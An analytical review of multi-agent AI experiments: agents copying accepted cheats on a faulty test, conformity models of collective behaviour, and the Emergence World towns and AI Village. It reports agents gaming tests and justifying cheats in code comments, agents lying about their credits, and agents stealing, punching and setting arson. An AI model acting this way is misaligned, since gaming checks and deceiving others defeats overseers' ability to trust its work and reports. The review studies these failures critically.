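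Both explanations seem to be partly right. About 44 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when shown only the acceptance sentence, 64 per cent when shown only an unlabelled cheat, and 96 per cent when shown an accepted cheat. These figures come from different experiments, so they show only roughly how the two effects combine. An unlabelled cheat also reveals that a teammate broke the rule, which an agent could take as permission. A cleaner test would be to tell agents that a cheat had been accepted but hide its code.

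Agents may also cheat because they see honest attempts fail. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The record of failures contained no examples or approval of cheating.

If permission is the main cause, accurate labels and early warnings should prevent most of the cheating, but if method matters more, the system also needs to remove rejected cheats from the record. Vaid suggests removing them but did not test it.

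### Why the same process keeps both good and bad behaviour in place

Following the majority preserves whatever the majority already does. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this tendency in nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They showed an agent what everyone else in its group supported and asked it to choose a side. The probability of choosing opinion A closely followed

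P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly split group then chooses A 60 per cent of the time. If a large group starts with less than about 40 per cent support for A, that support falls to about 3.5 per cent and stays there. If it starts above 40 per cent, it rises to about 99 per cent. Both outcomes are stable, even though every agent leans towards A. With β still at 2, the B outcome disappears only if h exceeds 0.27, where agents facing an even split would choose A at least 74 per cent of the time.

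The formula doesn't depend on what A and B are. If A is reporting a faulty test and B is exploiting it, conformity protects whichever behaviour most of the group starts with, whether honesty or cheating. For more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could remain stuck on the opinion its members would not otherwise favour. In one experiment, 35 agents with a fixed opinion joined a group of 50, and the group kept that opinion after they left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, where the model's bias was stronger, even 225 such agents made no lasting difference.

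The amount of honest work that agents can copy also affects whether a cheat persists. Hu and colleagues analysed a chain in which each agent sees k solutions that passed the tests. Suppose a small share x of these solutions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is then about kx. Let θ be the probability that it cheats after seeing one, and u the probability that it produces an honest solution that passes. The share of cheats among the next set of passing solutions is then about kθx/u, so cheating grows if

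kθ/u > 1

and dies out if kθ/u is below 1.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, cheating dies out if agents solve 80 per cent of tasks honestly, since 0.5/0.8 is 0.63, which is below 1. It grows if they solve only 30 per cent, since 0.5/0.3 is 1.67. In Vaid's experiments no honest solution could pass, so accepted cheats had no accepted honest solutions to compete with. This may help explain why cheating spread so easily there, and suggests that it would spread less where most tasks are solvable. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard tasks, cheating became more common even after the original cheater had left, as agents added code comments that justified the cheat more persuasively.

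Naming conventions and cheating persist for different reasons. In the naming game, an agent that departs from the convention loses points because its partner expects the usual letter. The convention would survive even if agents stopped imitating one another and chose whatever was most likely to match. In Vaid's experiments, an agent gains nothing from cheating in the same way as its teammates. Its code passes or fails the faulty test regardless of what they do, so the first agent to cheat benefits as much as later ones. Correcting the test would remove that benefit, but the naming game has no comparable fix that would make a settled letter stop working.

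Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Those tests would need to be correct, because a hidden test with the same wrong answer would still reject honest code.

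## Five simulated towns: how the same rules led to order, disorder or extinction

The experiments so far gave agents one kind of decision, such as how much to fish or whether to cheat on a test. Emergence World gives them a whole town, where they have to earn a living, can pass laws and can burn down the library. Emergence AI ran five copies of this town for 15 days in spring 2026, with ten agents in each. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

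### How an agent stays alive

Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving, talking, writing, trading and voting. It keeps a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships, so a conflict can still affect how it treats another agent days later.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with only three. To earn more, agents present their recent achievements at a regular event, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits to one another or steal them. A theft takes everything the victim has, up to 10 credits.

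Agents make laws at the town hall, where a proposal passes if 70 per cent of the population supports it. A law can amend the constitution, create an agent or remove one, so an agent can also die by vote. The instructions describe violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the arson tool's description labels arson an extreme criminal act, but the software allows all three.

### Five outcomes

Akkil and colleagues count a crime whenever an agent succeeds in punching another, stealing credits or setting a building on fire. They chart the crimes over time, and a company post, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives the totals. The table also shows lies that the researchers confirmed against the town's records, and articles that agents added to the constitution:

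| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 4 | 0 |

According to the post, the mixed town had 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown seems to use a looser definition of crime, since it includes at least one act of intimidation, but that should have made its total higher. The paper also gives both 28 and 56 as the number of arsons by one agent, Flora. The mixed town's exact figures are therefore unreliable, though these discrepancies don't change the overall picture.

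### Peace, survival and government

The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but all of its agents died. According to Emergence AI, the agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They visited few places, wrote little and cast no votes on the proposals they made. Grants depend on votes, so agents that don't take part in public life can starve even if no one harms them.

The cause of the Grok town's extinction is less clear. Fighting began within hours, when an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules, and the retaliation continued until the town died out.

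But crime alone doesn't explain the extinction well. The Grok town had about 46 crimes a day while it lasted, and so did the Gemini town, where nobody died. The Grok agents may also have neglected their own survival. One agent, Mira, had about 15 credits but never recharged, and kept telling the others that it was dying and needed one more credit. Akkil and colleagues do not give a cause for each death, so the published results don't show how much of the extinction was due to violence and how much to neglect.

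All the agents in the Gemini town survived, even though crime rose almost steadily for the whole 15 days. They formed more relationships than the agents in any other town, and gave one another 1.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 0.81 in the Claude town. They governed themselves actively, passing laws with the kind of split votes that Akkil and colleagues regard as healthy. But they also built elaborate shared stories that had no basis in the town's records.

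In the mixed town, agents voted and traded more than in any other town and visited every building, but seven of them died. One was Mira, which ran on Gemini in this town. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". To rebuild the population, the remaining agents then passed a proposal to create an agent named Lux, agreed on a welcome procedure and published a letter to the newcomer. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

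Akkil and colleagues define collapse as the loss of more than half of the starting agents before the end of the run. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but Akkil and colleagues apply the label only to the Grok town. They call the mixed town "complex" and the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunctional", even though they define dysfunctional towns as having an intact population.

None of the towns had a shared goal, so it is hard to say whether any of them succeeded. Each role came with an ambition, such as mapping the world or building a living culture, but the researchers didn't score agents on it. Most of their measures, such as the number of posts or buildings visited, track activity rather than success.

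### Near-unanimity in the Claude town

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour, even though they had been instructed not to vote for everything. Emergence AI itself calls this a rubber stamp, and Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* made the same criticism.

The voting rules probably exaggerate the agreement. The proposer's support counts automatically, so a proposal passes as soon as six others vote for it. If three of the ten agents oppose a law but haven't voted by then, the vote is recorded as six to none. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average, which suggests that voting often ended this way. But there was more recorded dissent in the Gemini town under the same rules, so the rules can't explain all of the agreement. Agents that run on the same model may reason alike, in which case ten of them provide much less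 scrutiny than ten independent voters would.

It is also unclear what the lawmaking achieved. The agents passed many laws, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. They also created one new tool, which they used six times. All of them survived, but so did all the agents in the Gemini town, who passed far fewer new articles.

The Claude agents were peaceful but not especially honest. Their 18 confirmed lies were the most in any town. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the records showed that it still had credits. The count overstates how widespread the lying was, because a plea to five agents counts as five lies, and all the suspicious statements in the town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also lasted much longer than the Grok town, which had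 a similar rate of about one confirmed lie per day.

The timing of the Claude town's deceptive statements is more worrying than their number. An automatic classifier flagged none in the first nine days, then 29 over the rest of the run. Eleven of these came from experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would respond. Akkil and colleagues argue that the first week already shows where a town is heading. That was true of the violence, but a one-week test would have missed all of the Claude town's known deception.

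### What happened to Claude in mixed company

The study's most quoted finding is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI concludes in its post that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is a single episode involving one of the two Claude agents.

That agent was Kade, and the episode happened on the tenth day. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none. Lovely's contributions included a brick monument to the agents that had died.

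Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than a new norm. It acted only against the agent that had harmed it, as a tit-for-tat player would, and there is no sign that it began to treat theft as normal. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Kade would have responded the same way to a Claude arsonist.

Chance could also explain the difference. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town, less than half as many as in the mixed one. If its behaviour had been the same in both, a single episode would have had a 69 per cent chance of occurring in the mixed town rather than the Claude town. The comparison is somewhat stronger if it includes the other nine agents in the Claude town, who also committed no crimes.

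The Grok agents changed much more. Offences made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding majority restrained them. However, the first figure covers all ten roles and the second only three, and some roles invite more conflict than others. Retaliation also led to further violence in the Grok town, so Grok agents may have fought less in the mixed town because fewer other agents hit back. The mixed population could therefore have reduced violence without any agent adopting different norms.

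The mixed town can't isolate the influence of other agents because it changed each agent's neighbours, the assignment of models to roles, the number of attacks and the number of deaths all at once. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences in the breakdown, so the town's history might have been very different if either had behaved otherwise. Vaid's experiments with planted cheats provide better evidence that exposure changes behaviour. A comparable test would put one scripted arsonist into an otherwise all-Claude town and repeat the run many times. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can simulate a rogue agent, but they didn't use one in this study.

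### How much depends on the script

Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town "several times" and report that the broad outcome was the same each time. But they don't say how many runs they did, and they publish detailed figures for only one run of each version, which they chose as representative. Readers therefore can't check how often Claude agents turned to crime when they lived alongside other models, or how much the number of survivors varied between runs. Agents in the same town also affect one another, since one punch can start a chain of others, so ten agents can't be treated as ten independent observations. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models or to draw causal conclusions about them.

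They also chose cheaper models instead of each company's most capable ones, and the version of Grok they used does not reason step by step before acting. The two towns that died out might have done better with stronger models.

Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, described the agents as "left to their own devices", but their instructions pushed them quite hard. Every agent had a need called Influence, and the instructions listed punching and intimidation among the ways to satisfy it, just before noting that violence is criminal. They also warned that passive agents lose energy faster. Some roles went further:

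- Anchor, the conflict mediator, was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations.
- Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was to take what it could and turn secrets into leverage.
- Flora, the resource strategist, was to use its resources to win loyalty or destabilise rivals.

These were the three agents in the Grok town's opening fight. The arson tool's description likewise told agents to use it only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads partly as a warning and partly as guidance on how to play such a character.

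The script cannot be the whole explanation, because the Claude agents had the same roles and tools and committed no crimes. The results show how different models respond to a prompt that both forbids violence and invites it. A town without the invitation might have produced much smaller differences between models. (Even the prompts were not quite identical, because each told the agent which model it was running on. A model that has read about its own reputation could act accordingly.)

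The rules were also less explicit than the company's summary suggests. The summary lists deception and hoarding among the prohibited acts, but neither the founding constitution nor the published instructions contain a rule against them.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that agents turned to crime because they had enough time to develop distinct personalities. This could fit the late lies in the Claude town, but not the violence in the Grok town, where the first punch came within hours.

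Critics have also questioned the categories. Gizmodo complained in May that it was unclear what counted as a crime, though the paper has since defined the term. The newsletter writer reamby, in *The World that deleted itself*, points out that the company designed the resources and the voting system and decided what a stable society looks like, so the towns were not a neutral setting.

### The remedy the company sells

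Emergence AI concludes that training alone cannot reliably keep agents within limits, and that future systems will need "formally verified safety architectures". Formal verification means proving mathematically that software obeys a given rule. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its product page, *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, offers businesses "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks". Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), quoted the recommendation without mentioning that the company sells such systems.

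This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but the study did not test it, because no town had stricter controls than the others. If the software had blocked every punch, theft and arson, the number of crimes would have been zero by definition, and agents such as Kade would have kept their homes. But the block would not have made the GPT-5-mini agents look after themselves, or stopped Claude agents from lying about their credits, since they did so in ordinary conversation. Rehm's fishery experiments did test rules that the environment enforces, and those rules hardly helped when resources were scarce.

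### A village without a control group

Results have been milder in the AI Village, another long-running population, run by the British non-profit AI Digest. Its 15 agents are built on different companies' models. Each has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat. After each session, an agent adds a summary to a document that serves as its long-term memory. By June 2026 the project had been running for 435 days, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026).

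The agents there work on shared tasks, such as building and testing a video game. Researchers have seen frustration and deception, but the agents mostly cooperate. When a GPT agent struggled to advance in the game, a DeepSeek agent appointed itself supervisor and demanded a progress report every 30 seconds.

It is unclear whether the shared work or the absence of instructions that reward social dominance made the village calmer, because the village also differs from the towns in its models, tools, tasks and contact with the outside world. There is also no second version to compare it with. AI Digest's co-founder Adam Binksmith compares the village to an ecosystem that an anthropologist can visit, and does not present it as a controlled experiment.
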